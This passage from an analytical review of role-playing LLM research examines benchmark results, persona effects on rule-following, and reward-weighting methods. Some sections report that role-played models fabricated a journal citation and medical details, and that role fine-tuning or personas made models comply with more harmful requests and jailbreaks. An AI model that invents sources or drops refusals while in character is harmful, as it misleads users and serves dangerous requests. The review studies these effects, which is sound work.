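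Even *TRACE Bench* doesn't report how often a model completes every checklist item for a role. Its main consistency score is the percentage of items completed across all roles. Suppose a model completes 95% of items and its failures are independent of one another. With 27 items per role, the chance of completing all of them is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, so the model could still break character at some point in three roles out of four. Real failures probably cluster in difficult roles, which would make the share of flawless roles higher. The developers keep a verdict for every item, so they could count these roles directly. The checklists come from role profiles, so they don't include format rules like the ones that RoleMRC adds.

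### The tuned models on other tests

If training on RoleMRC improves a model generally, the model should score better on tests that Lu and colleagues didn't write. They report that the training "enhances instruction-following without compromising general role-playing and reasoning capabilities". Whether this is right depends on what the trained model is compared with.

On IFEval, the standard test of instructions that a program can check, the tuned Llama model scored 46.6, while Meta's general-purpose instruct version scored 57.7. The tuned model may well follow instructions better than the base model it started from, which could only continue text. But Meta's instruct version is free to download and would have been the better choice for a task with strict format rules.

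These figures don't show that role-playing data made Llama worse at following instructions. Meta trained its instruct version for much longer and on different data, so almost any part of that training could explain the gap. A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same general data and add RoleMRC to only one.

Tang and colleagues provide an outside check on role-playing. They compared the tuned models with many others on CharacterBench, which has 3,956 characters and scores qualities such as memory and knowledge boundaries, and on SocialBench, which tests social skills partly through multiple-choice questions. These are some of the results for Qwen:

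| Measure | Ordinary instruct version | Tuned on RoleMRC |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterBench average | 3.726 | 3.678 |
| Knowledge boundary | 3.800 | 3.775 |
| Memory consistency | 3.938 | 4.175 |
| SocialBench average | 0.727 | 0.717 |
| Role knowledge | 0.904 | 0.868 |
| Role style | 0.793 | 0.757 |
| Understanding a situation | 0.308 | 0.683 |
| Conversation memory | 0.752 | 0.459 |

The averages are close, which fits the claim that tuning did little harm, but individual scores changed a lot. On SocialBench, the tuned model scored worse than the ordinary version on seven of the nine measures but much better on understanding a situation. Without the situation measure, its average would be 0.72, against 0.78 for the ordinary version. Its memory score improved on one benchmark and fell sharply on the other, so the two benchmarks evidently test different things under the name "memory".

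The score for knowledge boundaries is the most relevant, because so many of RoleMRC's examples concern them. The tuned model did no better than the ordinary one. This would be expected if it had learned to compare the subject of a passage with that of a profile, a habit that doesn't help with CharacterBench's characters because they have no passages. The tuned model did no better on style either. On RoleMRC's own style test, a tuned model had beaten gpt-4o by almost 20 points, but on SocialBench the tuned Qwen scored slightly below an ordinary model of the same size.

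The tuned Llama averaged 3.641 on CharacterBench. Tang and colleagues didn't test its ordinary counterpart, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model less than half its size, scored 3.681. On SocialBench, the tuned model scored higher than the smaller one, 0.651 to 0.633. As on IFEval, both comparisons are with models that their makers had trained more extensively. The results still suggest that what the tuned models learned from RoleMRC was largely specific to that dataset.

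*CRPO* (2026), a later study of role-playing, again includes the RoleMRC models among the specialised models it compares against. Outperforming them is a modest achievement, given their results against ordinary instruct models.

### Repairing one ability at the expense of another

Training a model towards preferred behaviour sometimes weakens an ability it already had, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Lu and colleagues looked for the cause inside a tuned model and tried to recover some accuracy on multi-turn instructions.

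They worked with neurons, the small units that make up much of each layer in a language model. For any given word, a neuron produces a single number, its activation. Each neuron also has a fixed list of weights, and the activation determines how strongly the layer adds that list to the model's internal representation of the text:

layer's contribution = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here a is a neuron's activation and v is its list of weights. Lu and colleagues mapped how active the neurons were when the model used its different abilities, then multiplied a by a constant for selected neurons and left everything else unchanged. This is a much smaller intervention than retraining the model.

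| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn instruction | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Role style | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Prioritized instruction | 83.3% | 73.8% |

The repair raised its target score by 1.5 points but lowered two others by more. A neuron that matters for overrides may also help the model keep its voice or notice a ban, and rescaling the neuron changes its effect on all three. Overrides and bans also often call for opposite behaviour, since the role must give way to the user under an override but refuse under a ban. A change that made the model slightly more likely to give way would improve how it handles overrides and worsen how it handles bans. The scores fit this explanation, but Lu and colleagues would have to look at the individual replies to confirm it.

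The changes are small when counted in replies. The gain on multi-turn instructions is six replies if that dimension has 400 questions, or nine if it has 600. On the 42 questions about prioritized instructions, correct replies fell from 35 to 31. Even if only those four replies changed, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. So the drop of almost ten points could be due to chance, although it looks like the most alarming figure in the table. The drop in style is smaller in percentage points but involves at least ten replies, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

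The published results probably also contain a copying error. Lu and colleagues give word-overlap scores for each dimension in addition to the judge's verdicts. The word-overlap scores after the repair are identical for role style and nested instructions, which is very unlikely for two different sets of replies.

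## Whether playing a role makes a model less obedient

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Yugyeong Ji and colleagues tested how well eight models followed rules with and without a role.

The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests in which the user assigned a role and then asked for something substantial. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role phrase, such as "as a data scientist", and discarded requests that depended on the role. To both versions they added the same one to three IFEval-style rules, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. This gave about 1,340 pairs for each model. A program checked each reply, which passed only if it followed every rule.

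An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-397B, scored other qualities from 1 to 5 using checklists that never mentioned the role. Expert depth measures specialist reasoning, such as weighing trade-offs and unusual cases. Completeness measures whether a plan, document or piece of code is ready to use. The last two columns show how the role changed these scores.

| Model | Obeyed the rules, no role | Obeyed the rules, with role | Change in points | Expert depth | Completeness |
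|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | −24.5 | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | −27.0 | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | −27.1 | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | −28.9 | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | −20.1 | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −17.0 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | −29.3 | +0.53 | +0.19 |
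| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | −30.1 | +0.05 | +0.19 |

Every model obeyed fewer rules when given a role, and most gave deeper and more complete answers. Ji and colleagues think the two are connected, because a role encourages detail and explanation, which compete with the rules. The table only partly supports this, since Llama lost the most obedience but gained almost no depth, and Claude lost 17 points of obedience but gained no depth.

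The scores are also oddly close together when the models are given a role, ranging from 52% to 60%, compared with 75% to 89% without one. Perhaps the role phrase makes certain rules hard for any model. The study didn't test another phrase in place of the role, so part of the drop could also come from adding any extra request.

### Four commas

Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the reply: required and forbidden words, how often a keyword appears, length, and the closing phrase. It fell less for rules about the outer structure, such as a title or labelled sections. A model has to write a title only once, but it has to follow a ban on commas in every sentence.

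In one pair, the user wants a regular expression (a search pattern for text) that finds mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and the added rule bans commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern, which contains no commas. In the role of an analyst, it also explained the pattern's parts and noted that the pattern "does not include commas as per your instruction". This response broke the rule because the text around the pattern contained four commas, including one in the opening words, "As an analyst, I will provide a regular expression".

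The model had evidently recognized the rule but applied it only to the pattern. The role gave it a reason to introduce and explain its work, and the commas appeared in the explanation.

The obedient reply may not have been the more useful one. Its pattern finds "13. Gehalt" but misses "13. Monatsgehalt", the usual German term, because it requires a hyphen after "Monats". A program that counts commas can't detect this omission. The analyst's reply at least mentioned the term.

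### Length, judges and human checks

Replies in a role tend to be longer, and a longer reply is more likely to contain a comma. To see how much length mattered, Ji and colleagues analysed about 33,000 checks of individual rules. They estimated that playing a role multiplied the odds of obeying a rule (passes divided by failures) by 0.124, where 1 would mean no effect. Adjusting for reply length changed this estimate only to 0.127.

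The estimate implies a larger drop than the table's pass rates do, which give a ratio of about 0.29, so its exact size is doubtful. But it should have changed much more if length were the main cause. Pooling all the rules could still hide an effect of length on some of them, because a longer reply makes a comma ban harder to obey and a required keyword easier to include. The commercial models are better evidence, because a role lengthened their replies much less than Qwen's and they still lost 17 to 29 points.

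Length explains more of the benefits. Across the Qwen models, a role raised expert depth by 0.97 points overall but by only 0.46 among pairs of similar length. The gain in completeness similarly shrank from 0.69 to 0.23.

The benefits also depend on an LLM judge that was one of the eight models tested and played the simulated user in the follow-up turns. To check for favouritism, the researchers had four judges grade the same 200 pairs, all written by Qwen3.5-397B:

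| Effect of the role on | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Completeness | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency between turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

All four judges rated the replies more complete, but Claude's ratings showed hardly any extra depth, and the judges' ratings differed on whether a role made the content more or less correct. The sample is a guide to the direction of each effect but not its size. On the full set, the Qwen judge's ratings showed a gain of 0.96 in depth for the same model, almost three times the gain in this sample.

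Three people also graded 100 pairs without knowing which reply was written with the role. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.60 and 0.70 with the judge and 0.62 with one another. They agreed with the judge closely on depth and completeness, less on unsupported details, and poorly on tone. None of this affects the finding about obedience, which didn't rely on the judge.

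### Invented details

A role may also lead a model to make things up. One user asked for a detailed medical case study. Without a role, the model refused. In the role of a medical researcher, it described the patient's scans, cited a journal article by "Smith, J. A., & Doe, R. L." and added a signature from a chief of orthotic engineering. Its score for expert depth rose from 1 to 5, and its score for avoiding unsupported details fell from 5 to 2.6. The refusal had received full marks for avoiding unsupported details because it contained no details.

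The general evidence for this decline is weaker than the evidence on rules. The average change ranged from −0.12 to +0.05 points, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. The decline disappeared among Qwen pairs of similar length. The judge also didn't look anything up, so a low score means the prompt didn't support a detail, which could still be true.

When the judge compared the two replies side by side, though, the reply with the role won on this quality in only 22% to 36% of comparisons across all six models with such results. Even if the problem arises because a role makes a model write more, the user still receives any fake citation in the extra text.

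### HAL 9000 follows instructions

The roles in these requests are mostly jobs, each described in a phrase. *Persistent Personas* tested fuller roles by giving seven models the profiles of eight characters from RoleBench, including the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the hapless manager in *The Office*. The models then answered prompts from IFBench, a set of 294 prompts with rules a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions.

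In most rounds of the conversations, models playing a character obeyed fewer of these rules than the same models did without a character. They also did worse on general questions at first, but on those questions the LLM judge agreed with a human rater only slightly more than chance would predict.

On general questions, the difference disappeared over a long interview about the character's life because the models stopped sounding like the character, not because they had learned to combine playing the role and following instructions. In long conversations about everyday tasks, the difference on IFBench shrank because the models without a role got worse.

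Larger models did better, with each step up in size narrowing the difference by 8.9 points on general questions but only 1.5 points on IFBench. In the Qwen models that Ji and colleagues tested, the drop instead grew from 24.5 points in the smallest to 28.9 in the largest, because the larger ones obeyed more rules without a role but hardly any more with one. Increasing size alone therefore seems to do little to help role-playing models follow strict rules, although developers have since released newer versions of all the commercial models in both studies.

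### Expert roles and correct answers

Many people give a model an expert role because they hope it will answer more accurately. Research on accuracy helps explain what a role changes, although a wrong answer isn't disobedience.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 roles on six models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, a role of a few words lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a paragraph-long role lowered it to 66.3%. They also asked Mistral-7B for the chance that two dice total at least 3. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. When told to act as a mathematician, it counted nine combinations below 3, when there is only one.

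Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of recall, but one of their results makes such explanations hard to trust for MMLU. Describing Llama-3.1-8B as a helpful assistant lowered its social science score from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but lowered its score on miscellaneous subjects by only six points. The researchers scored each question by the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, and the extra text may have disturbed those probabilities without affecting what the model could recall.

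*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) concludes that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. Ji and colleagues cite it among several studies in which roles had small and unpredictable effects on accuracy, and their own judges disagreed on whether roles raised or lowered it. The three studies agree that an expert role is not a dependable way to get correct answers. They don't settle whether it does harm, since the clear losses come from small models.

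Two studies report opposite effects of roles on format, but their findings are compatible because they measured different things. Hu and colleagues report that expert roles improve format-following, as scored by an LLM judge. In one of their examples, the user asks for an email requesting feedback from a supervisor. With a writer's role, the model added a subject line and a numbered list, and its score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10, although the user hadn't asked for the list. Ji and colleagues found that roles make models break format rules, but they used a program that checked only for things the user had requested. A habit of adding professional structure would raise the judge's score and lower the program's.

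Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to keep the benefits of role-playing without the losses. The model writes questions suited to each role, answers them with and without the role, and compares the two answers twice, in both orders. If the answer given with the role wins both times, it becomes a training example for a small add-on to the model, which learns to give such answers without a role in the prompt. A gate switches the add-on off for questions where it predicts no benefit. For Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the average score over all tests from 71.8 to 73.5 and left the MMLU score unchanged.

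That suits someone who wants better answers and doesn't care who gives them. It wouldn't help with Evan Brightcode, because the gate would drop his enthusiasm whenever a plain answer seemed better.

### When three different replies look equal

If the problem is that training rewards one ability at the expense of another, better rewards might fix it. Liao and colleagues tried this with a method called MOA, for multi-objective alignment. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of replies to one prompt. Each reply gets a reward, and training makes the replies that beat the group's average more probable:

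advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In MOA, GPT-4o gives each reply three rewards between 0 and 1, for basic conversation, role knowledge and role style. Suppose Evan gets the question about the slow database again and writes these replies:

| Reply | Conversation | Knowledge | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerfully rewrites the database query | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
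| Declines correctly but sounds like a form letter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Cheerfully declines to discuss a different question | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The averages are equal, so ordinary GRPO treats the replies as equally good. If the group contains only these three, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If it also contains worse replies, all three become more probable, including the one that leaks.

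MOA therefore concentrates on one ability at a time, which Liao and colleagues call the pivot. For each ability, it fits a straight line to the average rewards from recent training steps and uses the line to predict the current one. The difference u between the actual and the predicted average determines the weight:

weight of ability d = exp(β · u_d) / sum of exp(β · u) over all abilities

The ability furthest above its own trend becomes the pivot, because it is assumed to be the easiest to improve at that point. Suppose conversation is 0.01 above its trend, knowledge is 0.08 above and style is 0.03 below. If β is 10, their weights are 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18, so knowledge is the pivot. The three replies now score 0.45, 0.82 and 0.73, and the reply with the leak ranks last.

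A reply can still earn a high total while doing badly on the pivot. MOA looks for the largest set of replies in which a higher pivot score always goes with a higher total, and ignores the rest. Here is an invented group with the same weights:

| Reply | Knowledge (pivot) | Weighted total | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.30 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 0.65 | No |
| C | 0.6 | 0.50 | Yes |
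| D | 0.8 | 0.60 | Yes |

Without this step, training would favour reply B most, although only A did worse on knowledge.

Liao and colleagues also offer a proof that their weights produce faster improvement than equal ones. But the proof assumes that changes which improve one ability have no effect on the others. Under that assumption there is no trade-off, so evidence that MOA resolves one has to come from the experiments.

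### What MOA gained

During training, the model also writes down the role's thoughts before each reply, and one of the 16 replies in every group comes from GPT-4o. Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on about 310,000 examples from RoleMRC and another role-playing dataset, OpenCharacter, then trained them with MOA on 20,000 different examples from the same two datasets.

They tested the models on RoleMRC and on *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The latter has 200 roles, 150 settings and about 10,000 questions, such as which exercises a young farmer who loves fitness would recommend on a camping trip. A judge grades five qualities from 1 to 5: whether the role's action suits the situation, how well the role justifies its actions, its way of speaking, its consistency with the profile, and its avoidance of toxic replies. None of these measures obedience to a rule,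 so only RoleMRC bears directly on the trade-off. Its scores are percentages:

| Model and training | PersonaGym | Knowledge | Style | Nested | Override | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 46 | 68 | 70 | 46 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 4.58 | 49 | 33 | 51 | 66 | 88 |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 4.34 | 51 | 33 | 49 | 69 | 92 |
| Or MOA without the pivot method | 4.70 | 67 | 64 | 63 | 70 | 90 |
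| Or MOA without the thoughts | 4.71 | 44 | 83 | 43 | 30 | 37 |
| Or full MOA | 4.75 | 67 | 69 | 68 | 77 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 4.43 | 51 | 35 | 55 | 68 | 95 |
| Then full MOA | 4.86 | 53 | 99 | 63 | 58 | 81 |

On Qwen, full MOA improved every ability, as a solution to the trade-off would. Its five RoleMRC scores average 75%, compared with 57% after fine-tuning alone. Liao and colleagues report a 21% lead over GPT-4o, based on an average of 62% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's five published scores average 59%, which would make the lead larger.

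The pivot method produced less than half of the gain. Ordinary GRPO averaged 59%, and adding the thoughts and GPT-4o's sample replies raised this to 71%. Choosing a pivot and dropping conflicting replies added the last four points.

The trade-off also returned when conditions changed. Without the thoughts, Qwen's style score rose to 83%, but the model obeyed only 37% of bans. Full MOA made Llama's style almost perfect, but its obedience to bans fell from 95% to 81% and its correct responses to overrides fell from 68% to 58%. When the researchers rewarded Qwen for style alone, it obeyed 35% of bans, compared with 88% when they rewarded only basic conversation. None of MOA's three rewards scores obedience separately, so an obvious next experiment would be to add one that does.

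GPT-4o also gave the rewards in training and graded both benchmarks. It supplied the sample replies and had written RoleMRC's data, so the models may partly have learned to produce replies that GPT-4o rates highly. Two checks on *PersonaGym* somewhat reduce this concern. With Claude as judge, the MOA-trained Qwen model and GPT-4o tied at 4.66, and replacing GPT-4o with Qwen3-Max during training lowered the result only from 4.75 to 4.69. Liao and colleagues report no such checks for RoleMRC, where the gains were largest and the training data came from the same dataset as the test. They also found that MOA preserved general knowledge and mathematical ability, but they didn't run IFEval, which would have shown whether the models follow other kinds of instructions.

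### When a role should refuse

Training a model to play a role can also make it comply with harmful requests it should refuse. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B, each on one RoleBench character. The model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and the copies refused 75% on average afterwards. RoleBench's makers had deleted refusals from the data, which may explain part of the drop, but the character also mattered, since refusal rates fell further in copies trained on more villainous characters.

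Giving a model a role in its prompt can make it more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Persistent Personas*, models playing characters at first answered more harmful requests than the same models without a role. When Hu and colleagues told a model that it was a safety monitor, it refused 71% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), up from 53%.

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, SaRFT, looks for the training examples that do the damage. It measures how much more probable each example reply becomes when the prompt contains the role's profile, and again when the prompt also contains unsafe instructions:

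role score = log [ P(reply with the profile) / P(reply with no system prompt) ]

unsafe score = log [ P(reply with the profile and unsafe instructions) / P(reply with no system prompt) ]

If the unsafe score is higher, SaRFT counts the example as harmful for that role. The model still trains on it, but a penalty keeps its output close to the original model's. In a test with ten roles, LLaMA's average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests was 95% before training, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87% with SaRFT, with no loss in role-playing scores. Its resistance to jailbreaks recovered less fully, and was 79% before training, 46% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62% with SaRFT.
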